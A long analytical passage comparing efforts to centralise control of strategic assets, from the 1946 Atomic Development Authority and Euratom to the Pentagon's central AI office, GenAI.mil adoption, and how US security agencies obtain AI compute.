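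Ownership was meant to make cheating easier to detect. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to discover where the ore goes. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority's engineers would also learn about new methods by running the plants themselves, which would make the centre well informed in Aghion and Tirole's terms. They could choose designs that were easy to audit. The lease would give them a right to enter a nation's reactor, and they could offer technical help while they looked around.

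The consultants thought the Authority could "denature" its material, making it useless for bombs unless a nation made a large, visible effort to purify it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not possible. The Authority would therefore have had to supervise the "safe" reactors much more closely, or run them itself.

Custody was a deeper problem, because every plant had to be on some nation's territory. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host nation and that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They suggested spreading plants and stocks among nations, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no lead over the others. The Authority would have owned and staffed the plants, but the host governments could still have shut it out. The compute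 office would have a similar problem if it took over the signals agency's data centre but left it inside that agency's guarded headquarters.

### Why governments refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to a new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was separate from the American agency of that name. Baruch changed the plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and wanted swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union would have given up valuable secrets while the United States had given up little and could still walk away.

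The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June 1946 with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and have each nation punish violations under its own law. When the Commission voted on Baruch's plan that December, ten members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The following March, Gromyko told the Security Council that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

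Some governments outside the Soviet bloc also objected to international ownership. India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the majority's plan "in substance" but would not accept international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil remained in private hands. She thought full inspection and control of production would be enough, according to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand. The British delegate replied that international cooperation had always required countries to give up some sovereignty.

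Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the Authority would have run its plants. It does show how hard it is to transfer a valuable asset when nobody can order the owners to hand it over. A president can at least order the CIA or the Air Force to hand over an asset.

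The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. International inspectors eventually came with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the new arrangements as much weaker "partial measures".

### Nuclear fuel that Europe owns

Also in 1957, six European countries signed a treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, to develop nuclear power together. The treaty gave this central body ownership of nuclear material without moving it. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community". Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material "the unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards,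 health and safety rules, and an option for Euratom's supply agency to buy it.

Even in Euratom's accounts, the Community's ownership is worth almost nothing. Suppose a company produces enriched uranium worth €10 million. Euratom credits the company with €10 million because the uranium now belongs to the Community, and debits it the same amount because the company is keeping the uranium. The two entries cancel out. If the uranium's value later changes, the company bears the loss or takes the gain.

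Euratom has some control over the material, but most of that control comes from parts of the treaty other than the ownership rules. Its inspectors can check that nobody diverts the material to an undeclared use, and it can withdraw material from a company that breaks the rules. A regulator could have both powers without owning anything. Euratom also owns only the material under safeguards, which exempt material that governments have set aside for defence. Residual control, in Grossman and Hart's sense, belongs mostly to the user. Member governments can change the ownership rules only by unanimous vote, so any one of them can block a change.

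A law giving the compute office ownership of all government AI chips would change little if the signals agency kept an unlimited right to use the chips in its building.

### The map-makers and the photo analysts

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, came out of two mergers in which staff changed employers. The first began with a 1970 study that recommended uniting the armed services' mapping work. The proposal met "almost immediate and unanimous resistance", according to NGA's *Defense Mapping Agency*. President Nixon ordered a reorganisation of Pentagon intelligence in autumn 1971, and the Defense Mapping Agency was created in 1972.

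In those same months, the services were resisting Nixon's plan to unify code-breaking, and they kept their code-breaking units. One plausible reason for the difference is that map-making was not a critical task for any service. Commanders need good maps but can use maps drawn by someone else, whereas the services regarded their listening stations as part of their fighting forces. Two cases are too few to prove this explanation, but they fit Wilson's view of what agencies defend hardest.

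Imagery analysis stayed divided for another 24 years. The CIA ran the National Photographic Interpretation Center, and the Pentagon had analysts of its own. Keith Hall, who later directed the NRO, suggested a single national agency to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but other intelligence officials did not support him. He raised the idea again in 1992 at a breakfast with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, according to NGA's *Former NRO director shares his story of National Imagery and Mapping Agency*. That year the government created a smaller body, the Central Imagery Office, which left most of the analysts where they were.

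The full merger took place on 1 October 1996, when the new National Imagery and Mapping Agency absorbed the Defense Mapping Agency, the CIA's photographic centre, the Central Imagery Office and a Pentagon office that distributed imagery. It had nearly 9,000 workers, according to *DoD Activates National Imagery and Mapping Agency* (1996). The National Academies' *Priorities for GEOINT Research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* (2006) records that the agency also took in parts of the CIA, the NRO, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a Pentagon office for reconnaissance aircraft. Congress renamed the agency the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2003.

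Two things made this merger easier than earlier ones. The Gulf War had exposed shortages of imagery and maps, so commanders had a recent grievance. The CIA's leaders also favoured change, even though their agency had the most to lose. Gates thought the CIA concentrated too much on imagery at the expense of signals intelligence, and a later director, John Deutch, championed the merger. AFSA never had similar support from the Air Force's leaders.

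The merger did not make the staff behave like one organisation. NGA's *The National Imagery and Mapping Agency* describes internal rivalries in the early years, when map-makers and photo analysts each had a proud history to protect, and lingering resistance from outside. It says the rivalries faded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, five years after the merger. Imagery and mapping analysts then began to work in joint teams, such as one that helped select targets. Before that, the agency's best-known success was a project with NASA that used radar on the space shuttle to measure the height of most of the world's land.

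This is the agency's own anniversary account, and it does not separate the effects of the merger from those of a war, a bigger budget and better technology. But joint teams would have been harder to form if their members had still answered to the CIA and the Defense Mapping Agency. After the merger, the director could have people from both groups work together without another agency's permission, so in practice the merger did consolidate control over the agency's own analysts.

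The merger left some conflicts over tasking unsettled. The NRO kept the satellites, so the new agency still relied on another organisation for many of its images. The agency also had to serve both policymakers and combat forces, and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, promised better support for both, according to the military news service DVIDS. If a general and an ambassador need the same analyst at the same time, the agency's director can now choose between them, but one request is still delayed.

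### A Chinese force that lasted eight years

On 31 December 2015, Xi Jinping, China's leader, created the Strategic Support Force. It took over most of the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units, many of them from general headquarters departments that he was abolishing. The force had one commander and two main branches, one for space and one for cyber and electronic warfare.

Xi Jinping dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. Its space and cyber branches became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the networks that carry military data. All three report to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. Chinese officials presented the change as part of a wider modernisation and did not say what had gone wrong, so outside analysts have had to infer the reasons.

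Many of them think the force had become an unnecessary layer of command. The best evidence is that its space and cyber branches were nearly as separate when they left the force as when they joined it. Launching satellites and breaking into computer networks need different skills and equipment, so the branches may have had little to do together even under a shared commander. But separate branches can still plan well together, and outsiders saw too little of the force's daily work to rule that out.

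Corruption or distrust may also explain why Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its commander, Ju Qiansheng, dropped out of public view in 2023. Li Shangfu, a former deputy commander, was removed as defence minister that October, although the accusations against him seem to have centred on a job buying equipment that he held after leaving the force. But this does not easily explain why Xi kept the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, after replacing its leaders in 2023, or why he chose Bi Yi, a deputy commander of the Strategic Support Force, to lead the new Information Support Force.

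Xi may also have wanted closer control of the data networks that every service depends on. That would explain why he created the Information Support Force and attended its founding ceremony, but not why the space and cyber branches also had to leave their old headquarters. A redundant layer of command accounts for more of the reorganisation than either of the other explanations, though all three could be partly true.

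The American agency combined work that belonged in the same product, since a target analyst needs both the picture and the map. In Alonso and colleagues' model, centralising helps only where coordination matters enough, and coordination may not have mattered enough for the Chinese branches.

| Power | Atomic Development Authority, as proposed | Euratom, over fissile material | NGA, over imagery analysis | Strategic Support Force |
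|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how the asset is used | Yes | Yes, except for military material | Yes | Probably |
| Fund or defund it | Yes, with money from member nations | No | Partly: depends on larger Pentagon and intelligence budgets | Unclear |
| Assign its tasks | Yes | No | Yes, for its own analysts | Probably, under the Central Military Commission |
| Halt it | Yes, unless the host nation seized the plant | Partly: can withdraw material after a breach | Yes, for its own work | Probably |
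| Appoint or remove those who run it | Yes | No | Yes, below the director | Partly: Xi's commission chose senior officers |

### One government project for frontier AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works out how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should pursue one.

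The government might not have to buy the AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control how firms distribute essential supplies and compel them to accept defence contracts. A project that used the law to claim most of the available compute could leave nobody else with enough to train a frontier model. People disagree about whether courts and Congress would allow this.

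The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers a sudden takeover unlikely. It expects "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay in private hands while the government first requires information about models, then sets conditions on their release, and later claims priority over computing capacity. A formal takeover would probably need a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous leap in a model's abilities. Even so, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI.

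Supporters can argue that a single project would guard its models better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. A single project could also pause when it found a danger without being overtaken by an American competitor, though a Chinese one still might overtake it. The 1946 argument about inspectors also applies, because officials who build frontier models would know better what to look for in other people's.

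If five laboratories each have a 5% chance a year of losing their model weights to a foreign spy agency, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A thief needs only one good copy, so if the five models are about equally capable, a single project is safer as long as its own annual risk stays below 23%. It might not, because every spy agency would concentrate on that project.

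Having several laboratories makes a total breakdown less likely, however. If each of five laboratories' services is down 5% of the time, again independently, all five will be down together for about ten seconds a year. A single project with the same reliability would leave its users without service for 18 days a year. A mistake could do more lasting damage than an outage. If the single project's safety tests missed a flaw, there would be no rival laboratory with a different model or different tests, whereas the United States could fall back on CORONA when SAMOS failed.

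### What the agencies would do next

A single project would probably respond to its users more slowly. An agency that now adjusts its own system in an afternoon would have to wait its turn, and engineers racing to build AGI might regard its request as a distraction. General Moore had the same complaint about the air tasking order. The project could reduce the problem by placing its own staff inside the agencies, as NGA does with many of its customers.

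Agencies that lose a capability may also rebuild it, much as the Air Force planned its own processing centre under AFSA. An intelligence agency could do this today with rented chips and a model whose weights anyone can download. This model would be weaker than the project's best, but it might be good enough for most work, and the agency would control it. To prevent this, the project would have to control the substitutes as well as its own model.

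The consultants of 1946 wanted a monopoly on uranium for much the same reason, but their task was easier because bomb-making depended on a scarce ore and huge plants. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already spread widely through the economy, private companies drive its development, and outsiders would find AI work harder to verify. Signore Galilei concludes that a monopoly may be much less feasible than targeted enforcement. Compute is the closest equivalent to uranium because frontier training needs many chips, but smaller clusters can still run models that others have trained.

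Researchers are harder to transfer than chips. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute, and the same could happen in America. Barnard and colleagues expected their Authority to attract good scientists because it would do original research instead of policing other people's. A government AI project could also offer original research, but it would have to compete with private salaries unless it were the only place to do frontier work. In that case, it would depend on people who had not chosen to join it.

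A project that succeeded in all this would put the five powers in the hands of whoever ran it. The director could see every use of the most capable model in the country, deny it to an agency that had fallen out of favour, and choose the people who might otherwise object. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and there would be plans for responding to an attempt by insiders to seize power.

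But this board would itself be a central body overseeing an asset that other people operate. It would have the formal right to stop a training run, but the engineers would learn of any reason to stop it before the board did. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the engineers to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing effort behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.

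For emergencies, she suggests copying the system that American intelligence agencies use for their most urgent warnings. In its first year, around 1959, the system cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A manager could still decide not to send a warning, so she would also give engineers a protected way to object, with a representative to argue their case anonymously.

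## Has the Pentagon's central AI office been able to direct the armed services?

The Army, Navy and Air Force buy and run their own AI systems. The Pentagon has never merged this work into one agency, as the US government did with mapping and imagery in 1996, when the analysts moved to a new employer. Instead, a central office has tried since 2018 to get the services to work together. The office began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in late 2021, and has been the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November 2026.

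### A centre with a list

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed a central organisation for applied AI research. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan established the Joint AI Center on 27 June 2018, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. His memo encouraged the services to work with the centre on new AI projects and required them to coordinate with it on any that cost more than $15 million a year.

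Congress ordered a study of the Pentagon's AI work, and the centre's director commissioned RAND to conduct it. For *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) drew on 68 interviews with federal officials, 59 of them in the Pentagon, plus 25 in industry and nine with academics. They also wrote six historical case studies. They found serious problems in every area they assessed, including organisation, data and staffing.

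The central AI office could not direct the services' AI spending or halt a project that conflicted with the Pentagon's strategy. It could keep a list of AI projects, but nobody had settled what counted as an AI project. Breaking Defense (2019) quotes RAND's finding that Pentagon budgets did not record AI that was a small part of a larger platform, so a targeting aid inside a new tank might never appear in them. Many of the people RAND interviewed were unsure what the office was for. The services' own AI strategies also differed, with the Army's concentrating on combat operations and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure.

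RAND offered two remedies. The first would have given the central office authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. That would probably have required a new law, and Congress had just moved power the other way by returning much control over purchasing to the services in 2018. The second would have created a council of service representatives, strengthened the AI offices inside each service, and let the central office's director take proposals to the deputy secretary's management forum at least once a year. Under this plan, the central office would still have needed the deputy secretary to overrule a service.

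The centre paid for RAND's study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power. But there is other evidence that it was weak. Breaking Defense reports that the centre could give the services only guidance, even after the deputy secretary made its director the senior official for coordinating AI in October 2019.

### A merger that left the services' programmes alone

The AI office created in late 2021 combined the Joint AI Center with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer's staff and two programmes, Advana and Maven, according to MeriTalk. Advana is a data platform, and Maven began as a project to help analysts search drone video. Running these programmes gave the office some control over systems that other parts of the Pentagon used. But the office absorbed none of the services' own AI organisations.

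The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the results several times. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its auditors surveyed the whole department, interviewed officials and reviewed nine AI strategies and plans. The plans did not fully describe resources or risks, and the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations and has carried out six. The seventh, to define the roles and responsibilities of the services and other organisations that work together on AI, is still open. Getting the services to agree on who decides what has apparently been harder than writing strategies. The AI office received its charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive that would set out everyone else's role.

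In June 2023 GAO issued a second report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for which it collected information from 13 companies on how they buy AI. The Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, so GAO recommended that the AI office write some and that each service then adapt it. In February 2025 the Navy reported that it was still waiting for the guidance and that several of its commands had started drafting their own policies. GAO had told the services to act after the AI office did, so the Navy was not defying the office. But when the central office is slow, the services are left to write their own rules, which the office may later have to undo.

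That December, a third report with the same title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workers or the posts that needed AI skills. The Pentagon expected to finish fixing this by March 2027. Until then, the AI office will struggle to check a service's claim that it has no AI engineers to spare for a joint project.

In August 2025 the Pentagon put its AI office under Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. Until then the office had reported directly to the deputy secretary. An official told MeriTalk that the move would add no layers of review and that the office would keep all its legal responsibilities. By January 2026 Michael was the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and oversaw six innovation bodies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.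 The reorganisation therefore gave Michael more power but gave the AI office none of the five powers over the services. The office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff since the start of the second Trump administration.

### What the January 2026 memo added

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) gave the office its first real power over something the services held, their data. The services had 30 days to hand over catalogues of it. The office could then "direct release" of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denied a request from the office had to justify the denial to Michael within seven days, and he would either resolve the dispute or refer it to the deputy secretary.

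The memo also told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute and escalate other obstacles. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* places this team in Michael's organisation, so the power to waive rules belongs to him rather than to the AI office. The board can waive an internal rule that requires another test before the Air Force installs a model, but if the Air Force simply prefers its own model, there is no rule to waive. The board's authority also does not help anyone stop a service from using a system that works badly.

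Security approvals show the limits of waiving rules case by case. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, but *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. The services don't have to accept each other's tests. If the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy will evaluate it from the beginning. Courtney points out that the board acts only after something has gone wrong. It also meets monthly, so a problem that arises just after one meeting could go unaddressed for nearly all of the 30 days.

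The memo gave the office influence over funding but no control of it. The office designs measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and the Pentagon is to base future funding mainly on those measures. A different official reviews the funding of exercises that make little use of AI. The services also choose their own AI leads and the projects in which they will follow the centre's example. One of the memo's headings puts competition above "Centralized Planning", so Hegseth was not trying to bring every AI programme under one office.

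He did want quick results from seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, software for simulating battles, and AI agents to help plan campaigns. Each project had six months to produce a demonstration by its intended users.

### Taking disputes to the deputy secretary

The right to escalate a refusal makes it harder for a service to ignore the AI office. In 1950, AFSA's director protested about the Air Force's plan for a processing centre, but the Joint Chiefs never ruled on the protest. Under the 2026 memo, a service that withholds data must give its reasons within a week. But the memo sets no deadline for a ruling, and the service keeps the data until there is one. In the hypothetical emergency over 10,000 chips, a similar rule would let the signals agency wait until the seventh day to give its reasons, when only three days of the emergency would be left.

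Escalation is therefore better suited to standing refusals, such as when a service never shares its maintenance records. Even then, the deputy secretary decides, so the AI office has real authority only if it can count on his support. If he is slow or compromises, the services will learn that they can refuse and wait, a lesson other agencies could also draw from Dennis Blair's defeat by the CIA. He also has the rest of the Pentagon to run, so the office can't bring him every dispute. The memo alone cannot show whether the office would get data that a service badly wanted to keep.

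The office's second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, described its position in much the same way at a conference in October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said "the expectation from the top" was that organisations would share their data. He added that his office needed the cooperation of the rest of the department and of private companies. Officials often speak politely about their partners at conferences, so that remark is only weak evidence of the office's limits. But the pressure to share data that he described came from the Pentagon's leaders, not from his own office.

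### How many people use GenAI.mil?

The GenAI.mil hub is the best evidence that the central office can change what the services do. It opened on 9 December 2025 and had 1.1 million users by early February, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. By 1 September it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about three million (Fortune, 2026). Later that month an official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

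In May 2026 Michael reported that the number of AI users in the Pentagon had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Smith says more than 1.3 million of them, or at least 87%, used GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), published three weeks later, says all 1.5 million did. By either count, most of the Pentagon's AI users were on the central platform.

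The starting figure of 80,000 is much less convincing. The Air Force opened a chatbot called NIPRGPT to people across the Pentagon in June 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that the chatbot reached 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 before it closed in December 2025. Michael may have been counting people who used AI regularly, while the Air Force counted everyone who had ever tried its chatbot. But if both counted users in the same way, the number roughly doubled rather than growing nearly nineteenfold, as his comparison implies.

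| Starting figure | Users in May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (Michael) | 1.5 million | 18.8 times |
| 700,000 (NIPRGPT alone) | 1.5 million | 2.1 times |

Even a doubling in a few months is impressive for a government computer system. People had practical reasons to use the hub. Michael said, for example, that an annual report to Congress that once took 200 staff hours now takes five. Hegseth had also told nearly all employees to use GenAI.mil, so the user count partly measures compliance with his instruction.

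### Which chatbots the services gave up

Before GenAI.mil, each service decided which chatbots could run on its networks. In April 2025 the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT, citing concerns about security and data. Gabriel Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. A few weeks later the Army introduced its own platform.

By February 2026 the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force had all adopted GenAI.mil, the central hub, and the Navy had made it mandatory. The Air Force shut its own platform, NIPRGPT, on 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to move their work and no tool for exporting it. By accepting this disruption, the Air Force did more than offer its staff an additional tool.

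But the Air Force does not seem to have objected. It had always described NIPRGPT as an experiment and already planned to close it in 2026. The Army is a better test, because it had built something it wanted to keep. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026), the Army made GenAI.mil available to all its staff but kept its research chatbot, CamoGPT, and its separate workspace, which offers more than 23 models. The Army can reasonably argue that CamoGPT draws on Army manuals and training material that a general chatbot lacks, and that the central office can learn from the Army's experiments. Unless Hegseth or Michael ordered the Army to close these systems, keeping them was not defiance. Still, the AI office did not gain control of the Army's own tools, even though GenAI.mil was a success among soldiers.

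Chatbots were also among the easiest things to centralise. They belong to what RAND called enterprise AI, which covers office work such as managing health records. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021, summary) explains that computing power is plentiful for this kind of work and a mistake may matter little. RAND had advised the Joint AI Center to start there for that reason. Michael described the hub's users as average employees, as distinct from "the warfighters in Central Command". Drafting job descriptions is not what Wilson would call a critical task for any service, so none had much reason to fight for its own way of doing it.

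### The programmes the services kept

The services have kept control of the AI closest to their weapons, and they can acquire it without the central office's permission. Courtney describes three separate ways they do this. The Navy has a government-owned software factory that supports a common combat system for its surface ships. The Air Force wrote an AI buying guide with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but its own programme offices follow it inconsistently. The Army usually acquires AI as part of a vehicle or aircraft, and the office that manages that vehicle or aircraft also manages the AI.

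Much of the money is probably in such programmes. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, covering drones, vehicles, ships and their software. MeriTalk reports that only $200 million of this was specifically for AI and automation.

In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) released its own AI strategy, which follows Hegseth's memo in many respects. The department gives priority to the pace-setting projects and tells staff to use proven Pentagon-wide tools where they can. But it lists the central AI office among its partners, alongside industry and universities, and gives "decision authority" to the people who run each Air Force mission. It also takes a "decentralized" approach to data. So although the central office can direct the release of Air Force data, it still depends on Air Force staff to choose, label and maintain that data.

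There are good reasons for this. An engineer who works on fighter aircraft knows more about their data than anyone in the AI office. In Alonso and colleagues' model, local decisions work better when managers care enough about each other's results. The case for central direction is stronger when services buy the same thing twice or repeat tests, as with the engine and turbine software.

Maven is the main exception to this pattern, because the AI office runs a system that military commands use in operations. The system now combines intelligence, maps and battlefield reports. Palantir built Maven and supplies the software, but the office manages the programme. Maven probably gives the office more influence over operations than GenAI.mil does, because commanders who plan with Maven cannot easily replace it.

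### A new name and vacant posts

When the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, its programmes, contracts and partnerships stayed the same, according to ExecutiveGov. The change followed Trump's order on terminology and gave the office no new powers.

The office may even have become less able to use the powers it had. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website named only two officials. The Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. This is weak evidence on its own, since a website can leave out current staff. But GAO has also found vacancies in AI oversight. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees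 the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

Other Pentagon officials make decisions that an outsider might expect the AI office to make. For example, the chief information officer signed the March 2026 memo on exemptions from a ban on the AI company Anthropic's tools, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026).

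| Power over the services' AI | Joint AI Center, 2018–21 | Chief Digital and AI Office, 2021–25 | The same office since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how it is used | Partly: a list of larger projects | Partly: an inventory that at first left out classified work | Partly, but more: data catalogues and project reports |
| Fund or defund it | No | No: paid only for its own platforms | No, though its measures may affect the services' budgets |
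| Assign its tasks | No | No | Partly: can direct the release of data, if its superiors back it |
| Halt it | No | Only on its own platforms | Only on its own platforms |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | No | No | No: the services choose their own AI leads |

On 27 October 2026 Michael asked an advisory board to study how the Pentagon's central staff should organise software engineering and delivery. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists options that include a new defence agency, a merger of existing units, and better authorities for existing organisations. These options concern the Secretary's own staff, so even a new agency would not necessarily take over any service's programmes. The board will also consider a common security approval for commercial AI on classified networks. That might affect the services more, because each could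 lose the right to repeat tests another has already done.

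## Who decides which national security agency gets AI compute?

No official is responsible for dividing AI compute among the national security agencies. An agency gets compute by winning money from the White House and Congress, signing a contract with a cloud company, or persuading another agency to share. A common security approval would let every service install the same commercial AI model on its classified networks, but each would still need chips on those networks to run it. In the spring of 2026, even the CIA and the NSA were short of such chips.

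### Who runs the machines

The Energy Department's laboratories have the largest publicly known government computers. Horizon singles out Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne for their supercomputers, and notes that the three nuclear weapons laboratories have classified facilities. Contractors operate the laboratories, which also work for other agencies. An intelligence agency can therefore ask for time on a laboratory's computer, but its request competes with the Energy Department's own work, such as simulating nuclear weapons.

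| Who runs the machines | Publicly known size | Who decides what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories | El Capitan at Livermore has about 44,500 processors; Venado at Los Alamos has 2,560 of an older Nvidia type | The department and the laboratories |
| NSA | Its Utah data centre was designed to draw 65 megawatts; the number of AI chips is secret | The NSA |
| Cloud companies under the CIA's contract | Five companies since 2020; the volume of orders is secret | The agencies that buy the service, on terms the CIA negotiated |
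| Cloud companies under the Pentagon's main contract | Four companies and up to $9 billion of orders | The Pentagon offices that place the orders |
| Pentagon supercomputing centres | Several centres that the Army, Navy and Air Force host | The services and a central programme, by agreed shares |

The CIA's cloud contract is the closest the intelligence agencies have to a shared data centre. It grew out of the 2013 deal with Amazon that James Clapper used to get the agencies to share computing. But the NSA has its own cloud contract with Amazon, so the intelligence community's two biggest users don't depend on the same agreement.

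The NSA and the CIA reorganised their AI work separately in 2026. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA planned a new AI centre, due to be fully running in January 2027. The CIA created an office as the single point of contact for companies that want to work with it, and that office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. A company with scarce chips to rent can thus negotiate with each agency in turn. The agencies have less bargaining strength than a single buyer would, but each can move faster without waiting for the other.

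### A shortage that money could not fix quickly

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The agencies' classified networks did not have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, so the CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing those models. The article relies on unnamed officials. A White House spokesman dismissed such reports as selectively sourced but did not deny the shortage.

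Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. At an assumed $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, power and cooling, $800 million would pay for 8,000 chips and $9 billion for 90,000. The 8,000 chips would not quite fill the signals agency's hypothetical data centre. Secure buildings may well cost more than this assumes.

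Even with the money, the agencies would have had to wait. They ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security. Grace Blackwell chips also need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, so Amazon could not simply install them in the existing rooms. The company had announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud the year before.

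The shortage affected which models the agencies could use. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using it. An agency's choice of model may therefore depend on purchases made, or not made, several years earlier.

OpenAI's head of global affairs responded to the news with a letter urging the leaders of Congress to work with the administration to end a shortage of "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane used the term for a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technicians under government control, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. His example was Venado, which Los Alamos had installed before OpenAI's o3 model was ready to run on it.

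OpenAI sells models to the government, so it would gain from such a reserve. The comparison with oil is limited because oil can sit underground for decades, while Nvidia usually brings out a new chip every year, so idle chips would soon be out of date. The reserve could avoid some of that waste by running low-priority jobs until an emergency. The letter doesn't specify who would decide which agency could draw on the reserve. The president can order the sale of oil from the petroleum reserve, and companies then bid for it, but an auction would be a poor way to choose between two intelligence agencies in an emergency.

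### The Pentagon's plan to own more of it

The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for its "AI Arsenal" in 2027, much more than the intelligence agencies requested. According to DefenseScoop, it plans to build secure data centres and eventually centralise supercomputing across the armed services. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* that the money would also buy supercomputers and set up a fund for energy, manufacturing, communications and logistics.

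| Money for compute | Amount | Position when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the intelligence agencies | $9 billion | Awaiting Congress in May 2026 |
| Money moved from other purposes | $800 million | Under way in May 2026 |
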